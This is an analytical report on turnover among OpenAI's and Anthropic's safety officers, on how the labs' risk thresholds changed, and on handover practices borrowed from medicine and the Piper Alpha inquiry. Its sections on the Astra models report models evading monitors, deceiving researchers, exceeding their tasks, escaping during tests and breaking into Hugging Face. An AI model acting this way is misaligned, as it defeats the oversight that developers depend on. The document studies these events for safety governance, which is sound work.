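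That term should have ended around February 2026. OpenAI does not seem to have said whether it renewed Agarwal's term or who succeeded Agarwal. Agarwal left the company in July, according to Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh*. By August, any new chair could no longer ask Agarwal, the group's first chair, as a colleague why the group had accepted a particular safeguard in 2025.

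One-year terms can provide both continuity and fresh views if the other members stay when the chair changes, but they provide little continuity if most members also change each year. The framework does not list the members, so outsiders cannot tell which is happening.

A chair who serves only one term also gets little practice. David Robinson, who worked at OpenAI for three and a half years, oversaw the safety reports for 12 frontier model releases. If those releases were spread evenly over that time, a one-year chair would handle three or four. The number could be higher if Robinson took on the reports partway through his time there, or if OpenAI now releases models more often.

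Safety leadership has been more stable on OpenAI's board than among its staff. Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair of the board's Safety and Security Committee in September 2024. According to Fortune (2025), Kolter's four-person panel can halt a release it finds unsafe. Kolter was still chair when the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano, who had worked on AI standards in the US government under two administrations, would join the committee.

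Kolter has therefore outlasted at least two heads of preparedness and a head of safety systems. But a part-time board committee probably gets much of its information from staff, and the staff have changed. The committee originally included five OpenAI employees as well as directors. Three of those employees (Mądry, Weng and the alignment lead John Schulman) had left their roles within a year.

### The teams that OpenAI broke up

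OpenAI has dissolved at least three teams that worked on the long-term risks of AI:

- **Superalignment**, which OpenAI announced in 2023 with a pledge of 20 percent of its computing power, was meant to find ways of controlling AI much smarter than people. OpenAI dissolved it in May 2024, after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left.
- **AGI Readiness** advised on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AI that matches people at most tasks. Its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned in October 2024 after more than six years at the company, and OpenAI moved the team's members elsewhere, as Obsolete's *End of an Era* recounts.
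- **Mission Alignment** lasted 16 months. OpenAI disbanded it in February 2026 and made its leader, Joshua Achiam, "chief futurist". Achiam left that July.

News reports differ in how they count the safety teams OpenAI has disbanded. Business Today (2026) called the end of Mission Alignment the second time that OpenAI had disbanded a core safety unit, a count that leaves out AGI Readiness. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) called Preparedness the third, a count that leaves out Mission Alignment.

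None of the three teams was formally responsible for approving releases, so their closures are weaker evidence about go/no-go decisions than the changes of risk leader are. OpenAI may still have lost useful knowledge when the teams closed, since a release reviewer might have asked one of them for advice. Some departures also resulted from disagreements. A better handover would not have settled Leike's dispute with OpenAI's leaders over its priorities, which Fortune (2024) reports had gone on "for quite some time".

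In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July and given the team's work to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biological and cyber risks. An OpenAI spokesperson told The Next Web, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team", and said that research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all report to Jain. As of August 18, the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

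The two accounts mostly agree about who does the work but differ over whether specialists spread across several teams still count as one team if they report to the same person. For institutional memory, it matters more whether someone tracks all the risks together. Suppose the cyber specialists discover that a model behaves better when it can tell it is being tested. The biology specialists would need to know, because their own results could be wrong for the same reason. Jain could pass this on, but is also responsible for the rest of OpenAI's safety work.

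There is also a case for spreading the work out. The Next Web points out that people may file warnings with a central risk team instead of acting on them, and specialists who sit with engineers may get a faster response. OpenAI slowed down its next model in early August because of the model's cyber abilities, so the company could still make a cautious decision after the change, though most of the people involved had probably been there before it.

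Switching repeatedly between a single head and shared responsibility may do more harm than either structure. In April 2025 OpenAI said that several teams shared the preparedness work. It appointed a new head the following February, then spread the work across teams again less than six months later. Each time, staff had to relearn who was responsible for what. A former employee had already told Obsolete in 2025 that they could never really tell what OpenAI had promised on safety, whether it had kept those promises or who was working on them.

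### David Robinson's resignation

Robinson probably knew the reasoning behind OpenAI's limits as well as anyone, though he did not hold a risk-owning role. He led the drafting of the current *Preparedness Framework*, according to 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), a Chinese account of his departure. He resigned in October 2026 with an essay in The Atlantic.

Robinson blamed OpenAI's culture rather than turnover. The company "has thrived by trial and error", he wrote, but its models had become too capable for that. He wanted AI companies to adopt the several layers of backup and slow, careful planning used at nuclear power plants. At OpenAI, he had never met a colleague with experience in aviation safety, nuclear safety or financial risk control. Keeping staff longer would not fix that, because OpenAI would first have to hire people with that experience.

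OpenAI replied that it was tightening security in its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers and improving live monitoring of its models (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, says AI labs should run like nuclear plants*). It also said it was making sure that its models did not become more capable than it could safely manage. These measures address the complaint about care but not the one about experience.

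*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework in August. Candela, who was closely involved in preparing the current version, had moved to healthcare, and Agarwal had left in July. If the rewrite was still unfinished in October, OpenAI had to complete it without the lead author of the version it was replacing. How much that hurt the rewrite depends on whether Robinson and the others recorded why they set each limit where they did, which is not publicly known.

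Some of the departures that autumn were involuntary. OpenAI said it had ended its relationship with three employees because they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. The Wall Street Journal reported that three safety and alignment researchers had left. Achiam objected that the company had not said enough about the kind of information involved to show that its action was reasonable.

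### Anthropic

Anthropic promised to appoint a Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes. Co-founder Sam McCandlish held the post until October 2024, when Jared Kaplan, another co-founder and the chief science officer, took over. AI Productivity reported that McCandlish would stay on as chief technology officer, so Kaplan could easily ask him about earlier decisions. Anthropic does not appear to have announced a successor to Kaplan.

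This handover is close to what the evidence on turnover supports for keeping knowledge. Both officers had been at Anthropic from the start, there was no gap between them, and the first stayed at the company. But two co-founders are likely to share many assumptions, so the change probably brought little fresh judgment. Kaplan is also chief science officer, which gives him reason to advance research that he may have to hold back as RSO.

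Looking only at the officer's tenure can also miss turnover one level down. When Kaplan took over, Anthropic was hiring a Head of Responsible Scaling. If that person does most of the daily work, the officer's 26 months may be a poor measure of how long the people who know the details have been there.

Anthropic has also lost safety staff, including Mrinank Sharma, a senior safety researcher who resigned in February 2026 and wrote of constant pressure "to set aside what matters most", according to Tech Brew (2026). The table excludes this departure because Sharma was not the RSO. Reporters who count departures among all safety researchers at one company but only the top officer at another will get a misleading comparison.

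### Labs with no named risk officer

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) urged Google DeepMind to establish clear decision-making authority and appoint an executive risk officer. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce risks from AI, could not tell which body at the company could stop a deployment without executives' agreement. At xAI, it found no evidence of a meaningful safety team and no procedure that linked crossing a threshold to a decision about release.

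It is less clear whether Meta has a risk officer, since the institute's main recommendations for the company concern whistleblowers, measurable thresholds and audits instead. The institute found that the safety frameworks of leading companies, including Meta, sometimes lack clear decision authority.

Someone at each of these companies still decides whether to release a model. If that person is a chief executive who has been there for years, release decisions may be quite consistent. But outsiders cannot check whether the executive's advisers change every few months.

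### The typical tenure

The table lists five completed terms whose length is known at least roughly. They lasted about 5, 7, 8, 12 and 24 months, with a median of 8. The median for the three heads of preparedness alone is 7 months.

Counting only completed terms understates how long people stay, because it leaves out those still in their jobs. Kaplan's 26 months would be the longest term. If Kaplan and Jain are both still in their roles, the median of all seven terms will be between 8 and 12 months, depending on how long Jain stays.

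OpenAI had no publicly named head of preparedness for about 14 or 15 of the 36 months from December 2023 to December 2026, or roughly 40 percent of the time. Excluding the months in 2025 before OpenAI advertised the job, the total would be about five or six months.

Tenures of 8 to 12 months are much shorter than the five-to-seven-year maximums that regulators set for audit partners, bank examiners and nuclear inspectors. But those maximums don't show how long people usually stay, and AI risk posts are new. OpenAI's Preparedness team is only about three years old, so nobody could have led it for five.

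OpenAI's risk leaders may not leave sooner than its other leaders. Its chief revenue officer announced in 2026 that she was leaving after eight months, and its head of enterprise sales left about five months after returning to the company. Business Insider counted 12 executive departures by August of that year. The risk leaders' short tenures may therefore be due to OpenAI's frequent reorganizations rather than to safety work itself. Turnover could still harm a risk office more than a sales team, because a sales team finds out sooner whether its decisions were right.

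Four of the five completed terms were at OpenAI, so the median is weak evidence about the industry as a whole. OpenAI also gets unusual press attention. Gizmodo joked that its safety leaders turn over like the drummers in the spoof rock band Spinal Tap, and reporters learned of Candela's move through a LinkedIn post. Reporters would probably have missed a similar move at a company that had never publicly named its head of preparedness.

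## Did AI labs' thresholds change with the people who owned them?

Three people headed preparedness at OpenAI in less than three years, yet in August 2026 the company still used a framework that dated mostly from December 2023. Anthropic has apparently had the same Responsible Scaling Officer since October 2024, and it revised its threshold for automated AI research four times over the next 21 months. If new risk leaders were the main reason that labs change their thresholds, we would expect OpenAI's to have changed more than Anthropic's.

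Two companies are too few to show what effect stable leadership has. But the date of each threshold change is public, so readers can check who held the post at the time and whether lost institutional memory, learning, competition or legal duties best explains the change.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

The first RSP, from September 2023, had no threshold for AI that does AI research. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic added one in version 2.0, in October 2024, because such abilities could bring advances faster than the company could evaluate the new risks. The same version downgraded an older threshold, for models that can copy themselves and keep running without human help, so that reaching it would lead to more testing instead of automatically requiring stronger safeguards.

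Version 2.0 also left more to judgment. Anthropic dropped a fixed sixfold buffer between current models and a threshold because it thought the science of evaluation was too immature to determine the buffer's size. Staff now had to argue that a model was far enough from the threshold, rather than rely on tests chosen in advance. In a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, one person objected that the chief executive, who helps judge that argument, is "hugely incentivized" to release models. Another replied that the old policy had never fully specified its tests either.

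In March 2025 Anthropic split the threshold into two levels. A model would reach the lower one if it could fully automate entry-level AI research, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up the growth of AI capabilities. The February 2026 rewrite introduced the ambiguous wording about compressing two years of progress into one. Anthropic clarified that wording in April. In the change log, it describes the April revisions as mostly clarifications but acknowledges that the one to this threshold involved "some substantive changes".

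Version 3.4, in force from July 8, 2026, gives two ways to cross the threshold:

1. Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at a competitive cost, meaning within a factor of five.
2. Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

Doubling here means two years' worth of progress in one. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each normally triple in a year, so models' effective scale grows ninefold. At double that rate, it would grow 81-fold (9 × 9).

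In the July revision, Anthropic decided that AI tools would not cross the threshold if they only kept progress from slowing down. Suppose a chip shortage would have cut this year's growth from ninefold to threefold, and AI tools brought it back to ninefold. The tools would have doubled the rate of progress compared with a world without them, since growing threefold twice is growing ninefold, but this would not count because progress might simply continue at its old pace. Anthropic wrote that the threshold is meant to capture the start of dramatic self-improvement by AI, and that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

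Kaplan became Responsible Scaling Officer in the same month that version 2.0 took effect, so McCandlish was presumably in the post for most of the drafting. Every later revision came under Kaplan. Under the policy, the officer and the chief executive propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps govern the company. Dario Amodei has been chief executive throughout. Turnover in these two posts therefore cannot explain the revisions since 2024, though the staff who drafted them may have changed.

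### Crossing the threshold on expected progress

The wording of the threshold became important because the evidence ended up very close to it.

In a February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models, reviewed the argument and found that the evidence did not adequately support it. Anthropic's staff survey had too few participants and too coarse a set of answers, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, but based on evidence that emerged after the model's release.

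In August Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". But in the private version of the same risk report, Anthropic's central estimate was just below two and it considered a higher figure plausible, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models of July 15 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

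METR also made its own estimate. Its staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, interviewed employees about fifteen times and examined internal data. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Scores on Anthropic's version of a broad capability index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8.
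- Other reasonable ways of analyzing the data gave results from 1.1 to 2.9.
- Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4.
- METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the speed-up.

The threshold of 2 lies well inside the interval, so two careful officers could look at these figures and disagree about whether Anthropic had crossed it. They might also disagree about whether the index measures progress in the policy's sense.

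On November 10, 2026, in an amended securities filing, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The policy allows this because the second test covers progress that the company observes or expects. Anthropic went from "not yet" to "met" in about three months, apparently with the same officer in charge.

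The April and July revisions both ruled out readings under which the threshold would have been easier to cross. A reader could suspect Anthropic of raising the threshold so that its models wouldn't cross it. But in November Anthropic said it had crossed even the stricter threshold, which counts against that suspicion.

However, the declaration required less of Anthropic than it would have under the old policy. In the May 2025 version, Anthropic committed not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Under version 3.4, crossing the threshold requires an outside review if the company heavily redacts its public risk report. Anthropic firmly commits to delaying development only in certain situations, such as when it has a clear lead over competitors, and says it would strongly consider a pause in others.

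### OpenAI's framework from 2023 to 2026

OpenAI adopted its first Preparedness Framework in December 2023, when Mądry led preparedness. The framework limited the development and release of models according to their risk and set up the SAG, according to the summary in AGORA's *OpenAI Preparedness Framework (Beta)*. OpenAI also promised to test for dangerous capabilities at least every time the effective computing power behind its models doubled. An outline on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, welcomed the idea of setting conditions in advance but criticized the thresholds as too high.

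In the April 2025 version, OpenAI said it would not release a model that reached the High capability level until safeguards had sufficiently minimized the risk. A model that reached the Critical level would also need such safeguards during development, even if OpenAI never planned to release it.

This version came out a few weeks after Candela left the role, but it probably owed much more to Candela's and Robinson's earlier work than to the vacancy.

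OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026, when Scandinaro was head of preparedness. The company presented it as an explanation of how its practices fit new legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for those practices, including ones that go beyond what the law requires.

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI said that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework because it no longer fit the systems the company was building. Constantin reports that OpenAI did this after its agents broke into Hugging Face during testing and its next model, Astra, seemed close to the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had not been monitoring the model that escaped. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that the company had underestimated what the model could do.

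That explanation describes a mistake about a new model rather than a forgotten lesson. An experienced head of preparedness might have insisted on monitoring, but the breakout probably began before the post became vacant.

Frequent changes of leader may even have helped the 2023 text survive. Someone who heads preparedness for six months has little time to learn why each threshold was set, agree on a better one with other teams and get it approved. This is speculation, and the April 2025 revision shows that OpenAI could change the framework despite the turnover. But a threshold may stay in place even after an organization has forgotten the reasons for it.

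### The two Astra decisions

A model reaches OpenAI's Critical level for cybersecurity if it can do either of two things. The first is to find and exploit, without human help, previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems. The second is to plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported OpenAI's early concern on August 7. OpenAI announced its final judgment on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100 percent on a public test of whether models can turn known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen the answers in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in some browsers. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws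 that nobody had reported. In trials led by experts, it broke out of a browser's protections to run commands on the computer and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

OpenAI still had to judge whether these results met the Critical threshold. The definition refers to "many" hardened systems, while the examples OpenAI published from the expert trials involve a browser and an operating system. A less cautious reviewer could have called the evidence promising but incomplete and kept Astra at High. OpenAI instead designated it Critical, the first time it had given a model that rating.

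OpenAI released Astra despite the designation. It had already paused some training for two weeks and held back certain larger runs for longer, and it judged the new safeguards sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5 percent of attempts to trick it into forbidden cyber work, compared with 59 percent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In trials designed to tempt the models to break into off-limits systems, Sol tried to do so 56 percent of the time and Astra in none of the trials.

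OpenAI released the model on September 3 as GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) disclosed that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol did, and that it sometimes succeeded when testers told it to evade the company's monitors. This result weighed against releasing it, because monitoring was one of the safeguards OpenAI relied on. Another safety leader with the same evidence might have waited, so the decision to release Astra looks less clear-cut than the decision to classify it as Critical.

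The second decision was a clear no-go. OpenAI canceled the October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026). In internal tests, the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond the tasks they gave it. In the same weeks, from September 20 to October 1, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models because a research model had gained limited internet access, according to the company's *Managing frontier AI risk*.

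OpenAI therefore made at least one costly no-go decision while it had no named head of preparedness and its head of safety systems had been in the job for less than three months. Turnover did not prevent caution in that case. But a model that lies to its testers is an easy case, and a change of decision-maker matters most in close ones. OpenAI was also under unusual scrutiny after the Hugging Face breach.

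The people with the final say had changed less than their advisers, since Sam Altman was chief executive throughout. The Future of Life Institute wants OpenAI to remove leadership's power to override its Safety Advisory Group. If OpenAI did, decisions would depend more on the group's members, so turnover among them could matter more.

### Matching changes to people

The last column gives the explanation that the public evidence supports best, which in some cases is not saying much.

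| Date | Change or decision | Who held the post | Best-supported explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Anthropic adds a threshold for AI research and drops fixed tests | McCandlish, then Kaplan | Learning |
| March 2025 | Anthropic splits the threshold in two | Kaplan | Learning |
| April 2025 | OpenAI revises its framework | No head of preparedness for a few weeks | Unclear |
| February 2026 | Anthropic stops committing to some safeguards unless rivals adopt them too | Kaplan | Competition |
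| April and July 2026 | Anthropic redefines the threshold | Kaplan | Learning |
| May 2026 | OpenAI publishes its governance framework | Scandinaro | Legal duties |
| August 2026 | OpenAI starts to rewrite its framework | No head of preparedness; Jain at safety systems | Learning |
| September 2026 | OpenAI calls Astra Critical and cancels GPT-6.1 Astra | No head of preparedness; Jain at safety systems | New test results |
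| November 2026 | Anthropic says it has met its threshold | Kaplan | New evidence and forecasts |

Lost memory does not appear in the last column, partly because it is the hardest of the four explanations to see from outside. A company can't announce what it has forgotten the way it can announce what it has learned or which law it is following.

### Telling the four explanations apart

Anthropic's change log is mostly evidence against lost memory as the cause of its rule changes. If lost memory were the cause, a rule would disappear without any sign that the drafters knew why it was there. But when the company moved full assessments from every three months to every six, for example, it explained that the shorter interval had led teams to favor frequent evaluations over better ones. Someone there evidently remembered the old rule's purpose and what had happened under it.

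The unclear wording of February 2026 is a slightly better candidate for an example of lost institutional memory. The March 2025 threshold referred to the rate of scaling, which measures results and is harder to confuse with researchers' productivity. The drafters may have forgotten why the older wording was useful, but they may also have just written an unclear sentence, and the officer had not changed.

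OpenAI's new framework would allow a better test. Former staff such as Robinson and Candela could list the reasons for each limit in the 2025 version before reading the new one. If the new text dropped a limit, lost memory would be the likely explanation if current staff had never heard the reason for it, but not if they knew the reason and rejected it.

Companies prefer to explain changes to their thresholds as the result of learning, which is a reason to check that explanation. A lab that has really learned something should sometimes make its rules stricter, even to its own disadvantage. Anthropic's record is mixed. In May 2025 it stated that its security standard did not have to stop sophisticated insiders, which made the standard easier to meet. But in April 2026 it made itself easier to challenge by giving the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request an outside review of a risk report.

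Timing can help too. Version 3.4 took effect on July 8, and METR thinks Anthropic's models may already have crossed the threshold by July 15. The closeness of the dates could be a coincidence, since July 15 was just the date that Anthropic's report covered. Drafts would show whether the definition came before the results if they recorded when staff first raised the problem and what they knew then about the new models' scores.

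Anthropic cited competition to explain its February 2026 rewrite. It argued that if one developer paused while others went ahead with weak protections, the least careful companies would set the pace. It therefore separated its own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry, saying of the latter, "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It also admitted that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. The Future of Life Institute calls the change a "walk-back" and wants Anthropic to reverse it.

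Commercial pressure may also have played a part. According to *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the company claims in its filing to go public that it will lose to its rivals unless it achieves AI that improves AI. Its business plan thus depends on the ability that the threshold is supposed to warn about.

Anthropic has promised that if all competitors with highly capable models can make strong arguments that catastrophic risk is contained, it will match or exceed their safety measures, and delay its own development if necessary. This promise could test its explanation for loosening its rules. If competitors meet that condition and Anthropic keeps the looser rules, fear of less careful rivals was not the real reason for them.

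Competition would have discouraged OpenAI from canceling a launch in September, because canceling gives rivals time to catch up. It would also have discouraged the extra monitoring that OpenAI introduced in August, which adds about 20 percent to the computing cost of the work it covers. Competition may still explain why the company released Astra two days after calling it Critical. Comparing the safeguards OpenAI required with those it had originally planned would help show whether it lowered its standard to save time.

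Legal duties are the easiest influence to trace, because a company that follows a law usually borrows its terms. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* defines the models it covers by the categories in the California and EU laws. Anthropic's RSP instead uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain meaning and leaves statutory definitions to separate documents. At both companies, the law seems to have added paperwork without changing the voluntary thresholds. If a future revision used a legal definition and took effect on the same day as the law, legal duties would be the obvious explanation, whoever owned the thresholds.

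A single change can have more than one explanation. The February rewrite also removed lists of specific safeguards for future models because, Anthropic said, it had learned from experience that they were too rigid. A new officer who read only the passage on competition might restore the lists once rivals became more careful, and find them too rigid again.

### What the records preserve

Anthropic's change log gives a future officer much more information than Daniel had. It records what changed in each version and often why, including the case of slowing progress that led to the July revision. For the largest change, it has only a single sentence about a comprehensive rewrite and a link to a separate explanation. It also omits who disagreed and what would make the company reconsider, both of which Ruth put on her page.

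Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, from October 2024, also describes cases in which the company had not fully followed the first policy, such as finishing a set of evaluations three days late. The lapses were minor, but a successor who knows about them can see which parts of the procedure are hard to follow.

Anthropic must go further in the risk reports it has to publish every three to six months. In each one, it must discuss how its safeguards have changed since the last report and whether its decisions to use certain powerful models internally between reports still seem reasonable given new information. Current staff therefore have to revisit earlier judgments, even if the people who made them have left.

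Since July 2026, Anthropic has had to share the unredacted reports with at least 200 employees. Before that, all staff with regular clearance could read them. Anthropic said it made the change because some of the information is sensitive and the company has grown. Having 200 readers still gives a lot of protection against one person leaving. If a fifth of them left every year, about 100 of the original 200 would remain after three years. But many of them might remember only the conclusions, and the detailed doubts may stay with the few people who wrote the analysis.

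Outsiders get much less information. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a serious reason, since the threshold concerns AI R&D acceleration, but the public record therefore cannot fully replace the memory of METR's staff. If they leave, their successors may need new access to the evidence to understand how METR reached its conclusion.

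OpenAI's plans come closer to a full decision record. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, the August post that announced the rewrite, OpenAI promised to document why it considers a risk acceptable and when that reasoning would lapse. These correspond to the "Reason" and "Reopen if" lines on Ruth's page. A month later, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. Ideally, these would be safety cases, which are evidence-based arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. OpenAI called this an aspiration and doubted that such arguments could yet be as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. By November it had introduced safety cases and required a review before a model moved from research to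 use by staff, and again before release.

Nobody outside OpenAI can tell how good these documents are, or whether a new safety leader could work from them. Anthropic's records are older but have been tested little more than OpenAI's. The RSO's duties include "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application", and the policy does not seem to require a list of those calls. While Kaplan stays, he can remember how he has interpreted unclear passages. His successor will have the text of a threshold that Anthropic itself found hard to define, but may not have the earlier decisions about what it meant.

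## Which handover methods and structures preserve continuity?

Anthropic's policy does not require Jared Kaplan, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer, to tell his successor how he interpreted the policy's unclear passages. OpenAI's published policies have the same gap, and California's AI safety law and the European Union's code of practice appear to have it too.

Other fields have handover methods that AI labs could use. The strongest evidence is for I-PASS, a structured handover between hospital doctors. In nine hospitals that adopted it, medical errors fell by 23 percent. Evidence on handovers between leaders is much weaker and comes mostly from accident inquiries, regulators' guidance and reasoning about incentives. Applying any of this evidence to AI labs is an inference.

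### I-PASS

Doctors use I-PASS, an acronym for its five parts, when one shift takes over patients from another. The table's last column applies those parts to the fictional AI lab where Daniel took over from Ruth.

| Part | What it covers in a hospital | What it could cover in a release review |
|---|---|---|
| Illness severity | Which patients are in the most danger | The next model will probably score close to the limit |
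| Patient summary | Why the patient is there, and the treatment so far | The last model scored 41, or 46 when regraded by hand |
| Action list | What the next doctor has to do | Regrade the new model, and test longer sessions with Ines |
| Situation awareness and contingency plans | What could go wrong, and what to do then | If the automatic score reaches 50, regrade before approving anything |
| Synthesis by receiver | The incoming doctor repeats the main points back | Daniel explains what the five-point margin is for |

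The last part might have helped Daniel most. If he had explained the five-point margin back to Ruth and wrongly assumed that it covered the faulty grader, she would have corrected him, which even a good written page can't do.

In *Changes in medical errors after implementation of a handoff program* (2014), Starmer, Spector, Srivastava and colleagues tested the I-PASS handoff program on children's wards at nine hospitals in the United States and Canada. They counted errors at each hospital for six months, introduced the program over the next six, and counted again during the same months a year later. Research nurses looked for possible errors in patients' records and staff reports. Two doctors then classified each incident without knowing whether it came from before or after the change.

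Across 10,740 admissions, errors fell from 24.5 to 18.8 per 100 admissions, and injuries caused by errors fell from 4.7 to 3.3. Injuries that no handover could have prevented stayed about the same, as one would expect if better handovers were responsible for the improvement. The spoken handover took doctors 2.5 minutes per patient, up from 2.4.

The study had no control group, so something else could have reduced errors over the same period. Errors fell significantly at only six of the nine hospitals, although handovers improved at all of them. Without one of the hospitals, the overall reduction would have been about 17 percent instead of 23.

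The types of error also give some reason for caution. Medication errors, the most common type, barely changed. More than half of the total reduction came from a mixed category and from errors in taking a history or doing a physical examination, which fell from 43 to zero. A fall to zero may partly reflect a change in how people recorded these errors, since the nurses who collected the data knew whether their hospital had introduced the program.

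It is also unclear which part of the program worked. The hospitals introduced the five-part format along with a two-hour workshop, practice sessions, posters, and senior doctors who watched handovers and gave feedback. A lab that copied only the format would be trying something the study did not test.

A larger follow-up covered 32 hospitals and both adult and child patients. According to ACP Hospitalist's *Resident handoff quality, adverse event rate improved after I-PASS implementation* (2022), outside teams coached the hospitals between 2015 and 2017, and trainee doctors reported harm to patients. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* (2022) notes that reported harm related to handovers fell by 47 percent. This result is less reliable than the one from 2014 because the doctors who reported the harm had also been trained to do better handovers.

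The follow-up, *Implementation of the I-PASS handoff program in diverse clinical environments* (Starmer, Spector and O'Toole, 2022), reports that the share of handovers with all five parts rose from 20 to 66 percent for spoken handovers and from 10 to 74 percent for written ones. Even with coaching, people left out at least one part in about a third of spoken handovers.

Better handovers do not always measurably improve patients' results. In *Sustained Improvement in Quality of Patient Handoffs After Orthopaedic Surgery I-PASS Intervention*, Stenquist, Yeung and colleagues (2022) found that eight of nine features of written handovers were still better after 18 months, but readmissions and several complications did not change significantly. They analyzed only 705 handovers, so the study may have been too small to detect a difference in such rare events.

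The main drawback is the time it takes to introduce the method and keep people using it. Hospitals typically need two or three years, according to *I-PASS reduces harm and improves communication*. *Addition of CORES to the I-PASS Handoff*, a study of one such effort, describes keeping up compliance as the method's most evident limitation and cites a 2016 study in which an electronic form raised compliance from 73 to 96 percent and halved communication errors. But a form can also make the method easier to fake, since a doctor can fill in all five boxes without thinking about the patient.

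### From a shift to a leader's whole term

*Secondary analysis of hand-offs in internal medicine using the I-PASS mnemonic* notes that a doctor on the night shift takes over many unfamiliar patients and has less supervision than during the day. A new risk leader is in some ways in a similar position, but the differences between the two roles matter more.

Doctors hand over patients every day, so they get plenty of practice and soon learn what they left out. A risk leader may hand over a post only once in several years. If the successor finds a gap six months later, the predecessor may have left the company and will probably never hear about it.

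The material is different too. In the 2014 study, a written handover covered about 13 patients, and most of what the next doctor needed was recent. Ruth would have had to explain three years of decisions, including some she no longer thought about. If a medical handover is poor, another doctor can examine the patient, but Daniel can't repeat the phone call Ruth had with a specialist before the last release.

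An outgoing risk leader and their successor may not meet. In shift work, one shift ends when the next begins, but a leader often leaves before anyone has chosen a successor. At OpenAI, about ten months passed between Candela's departure as head of preparedness and Scandinaro's arrival.

Hospital error rates should therefore not be used to predict how much a lab would gain. Repeating the main points back would probably help in a lab too, because people can misunderstand each other in any field. It is less clear that senior people would keep doing it, because most of the hospital evidence is about trainees. The introduction to *I-PASS-Based Handoff Pilot in a High-Volume Urban Hospital* raises the question of whether more experienced doctors would stick with the method.

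### Piper Alpha

Piper Alpha was an oil and gas platform in the North Sea. On July 6, 1988, it exploded and burned, killing 167 people. The public inquiry led by Lord Cullen found that a failure to pass on information between shifts had contributed to the disaster. The most probable sequence was this:

1. During the day, contractors removed a safety valve from one of two pumps, pump A, to test it. They covered the opening with a metal plate that was not leakproof.
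2. They could not finish by the end of the day, so they suspended the job until morning. The platform had a separate permit for other maintenance on the same pump, which had not started.
3. At the change of shift, nobody told the incoming operators that the valve was missing.
4. Shortly before 10 p.m., pump B stopped and the operators could not restart it.
5. They knew about the planned maintenance on pump A. Since that work had not begun, they thought they could use the pump, and they set about restarting it.
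6. Flammable liquid leaked from the covered opening and vaporized, and the cloud exploded.

Like Daniel, the operators had only part of the information, and that part made the wrong decision look reasonable. If they had known nothing about pump A's status, they might have checked more before starting it.

The missing valve was recorded in writing, but not where the operators would look. Permits for suspended work were kept in a different office from the control room, and the two permits for pump A were not linked. A longer permit would not have solved this, because the problem was where the record was kept.

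A good handover could well have prevented the first explosion, but the high death toll had other causes. The platform was badly prepared for an explosion, since its fire walls could not withstand one and its fire pumps did not start automatically. Neighboring platforms also kept sending oil and gas into the connected pipelines.

### What British safety guidance asks for

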